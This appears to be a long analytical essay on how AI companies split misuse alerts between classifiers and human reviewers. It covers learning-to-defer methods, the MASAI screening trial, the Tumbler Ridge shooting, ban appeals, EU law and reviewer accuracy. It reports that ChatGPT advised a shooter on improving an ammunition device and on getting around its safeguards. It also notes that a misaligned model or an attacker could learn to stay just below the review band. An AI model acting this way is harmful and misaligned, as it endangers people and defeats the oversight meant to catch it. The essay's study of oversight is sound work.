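Mozannar and Sontag tested a method for training a classifier either to label a case or to defer to an expert. Training always rewards the correct label, but rewards deferring only when the expert got the case right. They found the method effective in experiments on image recognition, hate speech and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts.

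*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) allows each expert to be a human or another model, and one version of its method starts from a classifier that an AI company has already trained. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee for each consultation, so the best choice is the expert with the lowest sum of expected loss and fee. Abuse detection already works somewhat like this. Kath and colleagues describe platforms that send content involving sarcasm, cultural nuance or complex harassment to a large language model because smaller, faster models misinterpret it.

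A cheap second model can take over much of the band. Suppose it misses 30% of violations, against the human reviewer's 20%, but has the same false alarm rate and costs 0.1 a case. It is then the better choice for scores from about 0.4% to 4.9%, and people keep only the cases from 4.9% to 17%. Low scores are usually far more common than high ones, so people could lose most of their caseload to a model that misses more violations than they do.

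### When there are too few reviewers

The rule so far treats each case separately, so it could send reviewers more cases than they have time to read. The company can raise the price of review in the calculation until the number of cases fits the hours available. At a price of 20, the band narrows to between 2.8% and 11%. When cases take different amounts of time, the gain per minute matters more than the gain per case. An alert that takes four minutes and saves 30 should come before a three-hour agent run that saves 300, since a reviewer could get through 45 such alerts in that time.

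Reviewers also differ in skill. Standard learning to defer would send every deferred case to the best analyst. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that when time is short, an analyst who is better than the others on every kind of case should get only the hardest ones, where colleagues are most likely to make mistakes.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assigning fraud alerts to analysts. The method learns to predict when each analyst will be wrong, using past cases that each needed only one analyst's verdict. It then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors while keeping each analyst within a workload limit. The paper tests the method on teams of nine simulated analysts. A related dataset, introduced in *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023), has 50 simulated analysts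 and 300 test scenarios. The error rates of simulated analysts are known exactly, but a company reviewing real alerts would have to estimate its analysts' error rates from very little data.

Some cases also have to be reviewed by a deadline. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, gives each alert in the review queue a time limit, because the payment goes through if no analyst reaches it in time. It cites earlier work that caps an analyst's daily workload or models fatigue. OpenAI's half-hour limit for serious alerts is a similar deadline, but if the team can't decide, it should pause the agent. What happens to a case that nobody reviews in time can matter as much as the order of the queue.

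### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 2% of the cases scored at 2% are violations. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results from a separate threshold for each category. In the worked example, cases with a true probability of 2% belong in the band, but nobody will read them if the classifier scores them at 0.5%.

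Checking the calibration near the lower edge takes a lot of work. A thousand cases at 0.9% contain about nine violations, and a reviewer who misses a fifth of them will find about seven. If the company then trains the classifier on the reviewer's verdicts, the scores will come to predict which cases reviewers judge to be violations, and these differ somewhat from the cases that are violations.

The company's own action can also prevent it from learning whether that action was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* calls this the problem of selective labels. For example, a bank that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent. Similarly, if software blocks a reply about a toxin, the company never sees what the user would have done with it.

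The costs are guesses too, and the band is very sensitive to them. Two managers whose estimates of the harm from a miss differ tenfold would choose bands of 0.9% to 17% and 0.09% to 2.1%, which barely overlap. A company would do better to state its cost estimates openly than to argue about thresholds, because a threshold depends on the same guesses but makes them harder to challenge.

Another assumption is that m is the same at every score. It is probably higher at low scores, because the reviewer and the classifier read the same text and the same disguise may fool both. If reviewers miss 60% of the violations that get low scores, the lower edge of the band rises from 0.9% to 1.9%. At high scores, reviewers might miss far fewer than a fifth of violations, because a reviewer who knows that nine in ten similar cases are violations should demand strong evidence before clearing one.

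The calculation doesn't account for adversaries. A user who works out roughly where the band starts can rewrite a request until it scores just below the band, or split it across accounts so that each part scores below it. They could also send hundreds of harmless requests that score inside the band to use up the reviewers' time. Kath and colleagues note that abuse often changes faster than safety systems can adapt. In misalignment review, the model itself could adapt if training or testing has taught it which actions get attention. A fixed band is a weak defence on its own, so a company also needs to review some cleared cases at random so that no score is completely safe for an attacker.

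### The MASAI trial

The best test of a deferral rule in everyday use comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial included 105,934 women screened at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned them to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI group in which a commercial system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without the software's marks on suspicious areas,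 then switched the marks on before finishing. For roughly the top 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
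| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workload fell by 44.2%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. But they might still have missed cancers that a second reader would have caught, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported after the follow-up that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do, but it doesn't establish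 that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

The trial tested several changes at once. Every examination in the standard group had two readers, so extra readers can't explain the 76 additional cancers found in the AI group. The marks and the visible scores probably explain them. The researchers showed radiologists the scores hoping that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The deferral rule itself saved work, apparently without a loss in detection.

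Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's top 1%, despite the instruction. A person may still need to review a classifier's most confident flags when acting on them has consequences for someone.

Breast screening differs from review at an AI company in three ways. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas an AI company must leave almost all of its traffic unread by people. Tumours don't change their appearance to get a lower score, as someone misusing a model or a misaligned model might change their behaviour. And the researchers eventually learned from biopsies and a cancer registry whether most cases had been judged correctly, while an AI company may never learn of a violation that it cleared.

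The trial's base rate is close to that of the alerts that remain after the first classifier. About 0.8% of the women in the AI group had a cancer that was found at screening or in the follow-up period, and about 0.9% of the remaining alerts are real. The trial's rate is nearly 800 times the rate of violations in the running example's raw traffic. The trial supports using a score to decide whether one reviewer or two should read an alert, but it gives very little support for using the score to decide that nobody should read a case.

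*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the older of two versions of a commercial mammography system gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If people and software made independent errors, the two shares should be similar. Part of the gap exists because some interval cancers were not yet visible, or did not yet exist, at the time of the mammogram. The rest suggests that software tends to miss what people miss, so using the software's score to choose which cases get a second reader won't recover those cancers.

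### When people with AI beat the better of the two

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. It did not test the software alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and included 370 measured effects.

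On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Measured by Hedges' g (the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores), the combination scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of people or AI alone. On tasks that required choosing among fixed options, as judging an alert does, it scored 0.27 below the better of the two. Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages poorly predict how any particular team will do.

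The most informative split was by who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. Three tasks in one of the underlying studies used the same interface and the same pool of participants, and two of them show the contrast clearly:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
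|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. People who were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell when the software was wrong, and they made the result worse by overruling it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier face-matching experiments in which people with AI advice also never outperformed the AI alone.

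This evidence bears only indirectly on deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice on a case and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Under a company's deferral rule, the rule picks the case and the reviewer then usually sees what the software concluded. The meta-analysis gives reason for caution about showing reviewers that conclusion, but it offers almost no evidence on using a rule to pick cases.

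The participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten had conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment was one session of 30 cases without practice. The person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.3 when participants got both the AI's explanations and the right answers, but fell short by 0.31 when they got explanations without answers. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain part of this gap.

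Reviewers at an AI company are more like the participants who weren't given the answers. They get a written explanation from the monitor or the automated investigator, but seldom find out whether a case they cleared was a violation. They have more practice than someone who judges 30 images in an afternoon, but without correction that practice may make them faster without making them more accurate.

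The company also doesn't know which row of the table it is in. To find out, it would need to measure how accurate its reviewers and its classifier are when each works alone on the same kind of case, but it has too few confirmed violations to do this for most kinds of misuse. It can often tell whether the investigator has evidence that the software lacks. Madras and colleagues assumed such evidence in their model, and it is the most plausible reason for a person, who reads more slowly and gets bored, to beat a classifier. A reviewer who gets only the same conversation and the classifier's summary may resemble the participants judging hotel reviews. The cases to send are those where an investigator has a real advantage because they can get more evidence, such as by asking an employee what they meant the agent to do or calling the owner of a server.

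## Which decisions should stay with people

When a company reserves a decision for people, software may recommend the action but can't take it. This is separate from a deferral rule, which picks the cases that a person looks at. A company can send an investigator a case and still let software close the account. It can also forbid software to contact the police, however high the classifier's score is.

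The cost rule in the previous section would have software decide near-certain cases, but a company may still want a person to decide them for reasons the rule leaves out. For example, nobody can reliably estimate the harm of a police raid on the wrong house, and someone who has lost an account may be owed a hearing from a person with the power to restore it.

### Five decisions compared

The table ranks five decisions that can follow an alert. The ranks are rough judgements, and single cases will break them.

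| Decision | Ease of undoing it (1 = easiest) | Urgency (1 = most urgent) | Need for outside context (1 = greatest) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a reply | 1 | 1 | 5 | Software |
| Halting a model's run | 2 | 2 | 3 | Software or staff may stop it; a person decides whether it restarts |
| Banning an account | 3 | 4 | 4 | Software in clear cases, if the user can appeal; otherwise a person |
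| Deciding an appeal | 4 | 5 | 2 | A person |
| Reporting a user to the police | 5 | 3 | 1 | People, with expert advice |

Software can decide whether to block a reply, because most of the information needed for that decision is in the text. If the software wrongly blocks a reply, the user can rephrase the question a minute later. Waiting for a human reviewer would make the product useless.

Stopping a run inside the company usually wastes some computing time. Restarting it is harder to undo, since a model that was breaking into a real system may finish breaking in, so people should decide whether to restart. OpenAI's half-hour rule for serious alerts already tends toward this approach. Withdrawing a model from every customer is a much larger decision, and software shouldn't make it based on one alert.

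People should decide whether to ban an account, because a business can't recover the working days it loses to a mistaken ban, even if the company later restores the account. The decision can wait while someone checks the account, since software can keep blocking dangerous replies in the meantime. People should also decide appeals, because the user's explanation is evidence the classifier never had, and a rejection usually ends the matter inside the company.

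An AI company can't undo a report to the police, and officers may turn up armed at the home of someone who was writing a novel. The company rarely knows whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone, but the police, a school or a relative might know.

Not every report to the authorities needs this much judgement. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Only 193 fell into the group that covers grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. Hash matches leave little to interpret, but violent conversations need more judgement because they can't be identified this way.

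### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

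Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. An automated system flagged the account, and OpenAI passed it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the account broke the company's usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the outcome in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. OpenAI closed the account for violating its policies but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

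People inside the company disagreed about the decision. According to The Decoder's summary, about a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some saw warning signs. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders then judged that the threshold had not been met.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the authorities released her name, and then gave the account to the police.

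O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before the letter, to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems.

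According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), a trained reviewer reads a flagged conversation in context and dismisses it, finds a violation or escalates it. A smaller set of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That wording is almost the same as before the shooting, so the main change is in what investigators may accept as evidence.

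British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest, and Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols, according to reports in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and would set up crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

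Seven families sued in April. Another 30 people who were at the school sued in September, after what British Columbia's premier described as OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and said that he oversees both the investigators and the legal department.

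In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, which by then included those of the province and the school district. According to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026), one plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California has a duty to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn anyone. On December 3 the judge ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8 with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

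### Detection, criterion or judgement

The classifier flagged the first account eight months early, but detection failed on the second. That failure mattered a great deal because OpenAI's only response was a ban, which does little against someone who can register again.

It is less clear why nobody noticed the second account. Its conversations may have scored below the threshold for an alert, which would fit O'Leary's promise to check those thresholds. Or they may have raised alerts that no one reviewed in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

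The software meant to stop dangerous replies may also have failed. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported in the autumn that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed, advised her on improving it and told her how to get around ChatGPT's own safeguards.

The best evidence points to the written criterion. According to O'Leary, the conversations that didn't lead to a referral under the old rules would lead to one under the new rules. A rule that requires a target, means and timing depends on details that few people would type into a chatbot. But OpenAI made that statement two weeks after a massacre, when it had little choice but to say so, and one case isn't enough to judge a criterion. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year look as alarming as hers did and one belongs to a future killer. Referring them all would also report 9,999 other people to the police.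 OpenAI would need to count how many past accounts the new criteria would have flagged, and how many of those users later proved dangerous.

On either account, people decided not to call the police, but whether their judgement failed depends on facts that the two sides dispute. If the plaintiffs are right, the people who read the conversations judged them correctly, but OpenAI left the decision to the wrong people, who were further from the evidence. If OpenAI's account is right, its investigators and lawyers applied a standard that was too strict, or applied a reasonable one badly. Without the text of the June 2025 criterion, an outsider can't tell which.

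The threshold also required OpenAI to judge whether a user was dangerous, which it was poorly placed to do. Investigators could read what Van Rootselaar typed, but they couldn't check for guns in the house or earlier police visits. A company doesn't have to be convinced that a user is dangerous before it consults someone who can check. But for some users any contact with the police is itself a risk, which is an argument for involving threat-assessment specialists before officers.

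### What appeals show about automated bans

Bans are far more common than referrals, and software probably issues most of them. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. Reviewing them all at four minutes each would take more than 500 people working eight-hour shifts seven days a week. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as powering detection and enforcement in real time.

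Banned users can appeal, and the results are one of the few ways outsiders can see mistaken bans. Anthropic (2026) reported about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025. Both numbers rose steeply in the next six months. The table also includes the two earlier periods, which Anthropic reported in February and August 2025. The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

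| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The classifiers may have become less precise, or Anthropic may have started banning a new kind of account on weaker evidence. The people who hear appeals may also have become more willing to overturn bans. Readers can't tell from the counts which of these happened.

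The 10.6% describes only the users who appealed, who may differ greatly from those who didn't, so it doesn't mean that one ban in ten was wrong. Two companies that make mistakes equally often can have very different overturn rates. In a hypothetical case, each bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. At the first, 30 wrongly banned users and 70 others appeal, and reviewers restore 24 accounts, so the overturn rate is 24%. The second hides its appeal form, so only ten wrongly banned users appeal, along with 190 persistent spammers. Reviewers restore eight accounts, an overturn rate of 4%.

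If every overturned ban was a mistake, Anthropic made at least 42,000 mistaken bans in six months, or 0.4% of its bans. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. It could be higher still, because innocent users who rarely used Claude may not bother to appeal, and reviewers who trust the classifier may uphold bad bans. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users can also reach the appeal form only while logged in to the banned account.

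Appeals can reveal wrongful bans but not missed violations, because users who should have been banned have no reason to appeal. A mistaken report to the police may also go unchallenged if the person reported doesn't know about it.

In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers out of their offices, YouTube ran something close to an experiment by letting software remove more videos without human review. Removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstated videos from 41,000 to 161,000, so the share of appeals that succeeded went from about a quarter to about half. In September, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing human moderators back into more of the work.

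The share of removals that users appealed stayed just under 3%, so a change in who complained is a less likely explanation here than at most companies. But YouTube had also told its systems to err on the side of removal, so the fall in accuracy reflects a lower threshold as well as the missing reviewers. During this period, YouTube let software remove videos, but it generally gave no strike, the penalty that can lead to a creator losing the whole channel, for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident of a violation.

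### What the law requires

European law comes closest to giving users a right to a human decision, though it covers AI companies' reviews only in part.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A blocked reply almost certainly has no such effect, but a ban might if the user's livelihood depends on the account. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

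Token human review doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. That December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned loans, but the same reasoning might apply to a misuse classifier if reviewers almost always follow its output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that would give companies more room to automate decisions under a contract.

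Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' appeals and forbids platforms from deciding them by automated means alone. Requiring supervision is weaker than requiring a person to read every appeal. Anthropic currently receives about 2,200 appeals a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 46 people working eight-hour days.

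The duty also applies only to services that spread users' material to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously do that. Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act but says others don't. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search feature and the Sora video generator among the services it covers, and tells users they can challenge "certain" moderation decisions.

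Article 18 of the same Act is relevant to cases like Tumbler Ridge. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A suspicion is enough, which is a lower threshold than OpenAI's, which was "credible and imminent" planning. The Act did not apply in British Columbia, and it is debatable how far a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

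The EU's AI Act covers what a human overseer needs in the most detail. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 probably won't govern the reviews described here, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include a company's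 screening of its own customers for misuse.

### Ben Green's objection

Rules of this kind assume that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people respond to advice from software. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. They defer to bad advice and often override good advice.

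His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that requiring an ineffective overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can point to the official who signs off on each case to justify adopting a tool it couldn't otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the people who bought and designed the system.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification.

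One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, such as giving reasons, slowing a process down, taking responsibility for the outcome, and treating someone with a respect that a machine can't. An appeals officer who upholds a correct ban catches no error but may still serve one of these purposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price share part of Green's worry, though, and warn that lawmakers often put a person into a system without deciding what that person is there to do.

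Johann Laux takes Green's evidence as a reason to design oversight better. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes safeguards against both, such as requiring them to justify their decisions and to decide in groups. If OpenAI had followed a rule like this in June 2025, recording each reviewer's recommendation and the final decision-maker's reasons, it would be far easier now to establish whether anyone overruled the investigators.

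Anthropic's appeals process supports both sides of the argument. In six months it restored 42,000 accounts that a company without human review might never have returned. It also makes it easier to accept 11.4 million bans whose accuracy nobody outside the company knows. Green's test would require Anthropic to show how often its classifiers ban the wrong person, which wouldn't take much staff time. If two reviewers each checked the same 1,000 randomly chosen bans without seeing the classifier's reasons, at ten minutes per ban, they would need about 330 hours in total. If they found that 3% of the bans were wrong, the company would know the true rate to within about one percentage point, to the extent that the reviewers' own judgement could be trusted.

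## Whether the cases left for people are harder

Reviewers who work behind a classifier see only the cases it passes on. These are sometimes the difficult ones, because software has already dealt with the rest. But a case that a classifier can't sort reliably may be obvious to a person, and a company may send people cases for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that automation leaves people with harder work is about industrial plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating a process can add to the human operator's problems. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tend to be harder than the old job, because the operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. The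 operator is also less ready for them, because skills fade without use, and even an experienced operator may lose them after only watching an automated process.

Misuse review fits this argument only in part, because software is taking over some difficult work along with the dull work. Keyword filters are limited to what people can specify, but a language model can classify sarcasm without anyone writing rules for recognising it. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on Facebook's review queues, reported that the company still relied on human reviewers for "ambiguous content" that computers could not classify reliably. Platforms now send some of that content to language models, as Kath and colleagues describe. Facebook's parent company plans to give AI systems repetitive reviews of graphic content, but also reviews of scams and drug sales, where offenders constantly change their tactics, according to a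 company statement quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*.

Some violations never reach a human reviewer. In the running example of ten million conversations a day, nobody reads the 99.9% that the classifier clears. Those include five violations, which are probably better disguised than the ones it catches. People also decide some cases, such as appeals, however simple they are, because users are owed a human decision.

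The work that reaches people is often unlike an emergency in a plant. More than 99% of the alerts in the running example are false alarms, and a reviewer may need only seconds to dismiss many of them. Reviewers also don't always lack practice. Bainbridge made an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, since they gain experience through their normal work. A reviewer who judges 120 alerts a shift gets plenty of practice, though nearly all of it is in dismissing false alarms.

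The argument fits OpenAI's on-call teams better. They may go months without a top-priority alert, so they get little practice responding to one. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift just to get a feel for what the process was doing. OpenAI's teams have a similar amount of time, at most half an hour, to reach a decision.

### Four kinds of difficulty

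A case can be hard because the policy doesn't settle it, as with the question of whether the false tip to the Philadelphia police was "destructive". A clearer policy or a ruling from whoever is responsible for the policy would help, but more reading wouldn't.

People and models seem to find many of the same cases ambiguous. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy, and gave the same pairs to six reasoning models. When both posts contained the same slur, so the slur couldn't settle the choice, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. People's response times and the length of the models' reasoning were strongly correlated for averages across types of language (0.85 to 0.93), but weakly correlated for single decisions (0.15 to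 0.19). A company could therefore use the length of a model's reasoning to find the types of case that people will struggle with, but not to reliably predict whether they will struggle with a particular case. The task had no right answers, so the extra time shows more effort but not necessarily more error.

Other cases are hard because the deciding fact is not in the material under review. Two reviewers who disagreed about the script that logs in to a long list of servers would probably agree once they knew who owned the servers.

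Other cases are hard because someone has disguised them, for instance by presenting an attack as a school exercise or splitting it across accounts. These may not feel hard to the reviewer, who can read a plausible homework question, clear it in ten seconds and never learn that it was part of an attack. A company that measures difficulty by asking or timing its reviewers will miss many of these cases.

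Finally, a case may simply be long or technical, like an agent run with 34 hours of activity. A person with the right training and enough time will often reach the right answer, so the company needs specialists and review time more than a better policy.

### How the deferral rule changes the mix

The deferral rule largely determines which of these difficulties reviewers face. If the company sends them the cases the classifier is least sure about, many will be ambiguous under the policy. Davidson's results suggest that people will find these hard too, so the company would pay for slow reading and get unreliable verdicts.

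Sending cases to people by severity can instead make their caseload easier. Suppose people review every conversation that appears to concern biological weapons. Most of these might come from pupils, novelists and nurses whose purpose is obvious, so most verdicts would be easy even though the potential harm is enormous.

A rule that favours novel cases will tend to select disguised and technical ones, while a rule that favours cases where a person can add something will select those that lack context investigators can get.

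### When accuracy falls without any loss of skill

Suppose a reviewer judges 95% of easy cases correctly and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the cases are easy, the reviewer's accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

If only 20% are easy, it is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

The reviewer has become no worse at either kind of case, but the error rate has risen from 10% to 25%.

The table shows how this could happen to the reviewer with 120 alerts a shift. An easy alert takes two minutes and a hard one takes 12, which gives the average of four minutes used earlier. The company then installs a better filter that settles 90 of the easy alerts.

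| | Before the new filter | After the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Easy alerts | 96 | 6 |
| Hard alerts | 24 | 24 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Reviewer's wrong verdicts | 12 | 7.5 |
| Reading time | 480 minutes | 300 minutes |

The reviewer makes fewer mistakes in total, even though their accuracy looks much worse. If the filter makes fewer than 4.5 errors on the 90 alerts it settles, the whole system has improved. The number of alerts falls by 75%, but the reading time falls by only 37.5%. If a manager expected the reviewer to handle 120 alerts of the new mix in each eight-hour shift, the work would take 20 hours.

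The mix of cases can also make good staff look bad. A senior reviewer might get 97% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones right, but score only 79% overall on a difficult queue where 20% of cases are easy. A junior colleague who is worse at both kinds of case could score 90% on the ordinary queue. A bonus tied to overall accuracy would reward the junior reviewer and encourage everyone to avoid hard cases.

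Comparisons between people and classifiers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a classifier is right on 96% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. On traffic that is 80% easy, it scores 89%, well above the 75% of the first reviewer, who sees only the harder queue. But on that queue, the classifier would score 67%. The company should compare the classifier and the reviewer on the same cases, without showing the reviewer the classifier's verdicts, and report results for easy and hard cases separately.

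Meta's public figures show why the separate reporting matters. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports the company's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. The company and its employees could both be right. If 95% of posts are easy, for example, the classifier above makes 7% fewer mistakes overall than the first reviewer but a third more on the hard posts.

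### Evidence from other fields

No AI company appears to have published figures on how hard its reviewers' cases are. Radiologists, moderators and bank investigators have been reviewing cases left by filters for longer, and their experience is mixed on whether those cases are harder.

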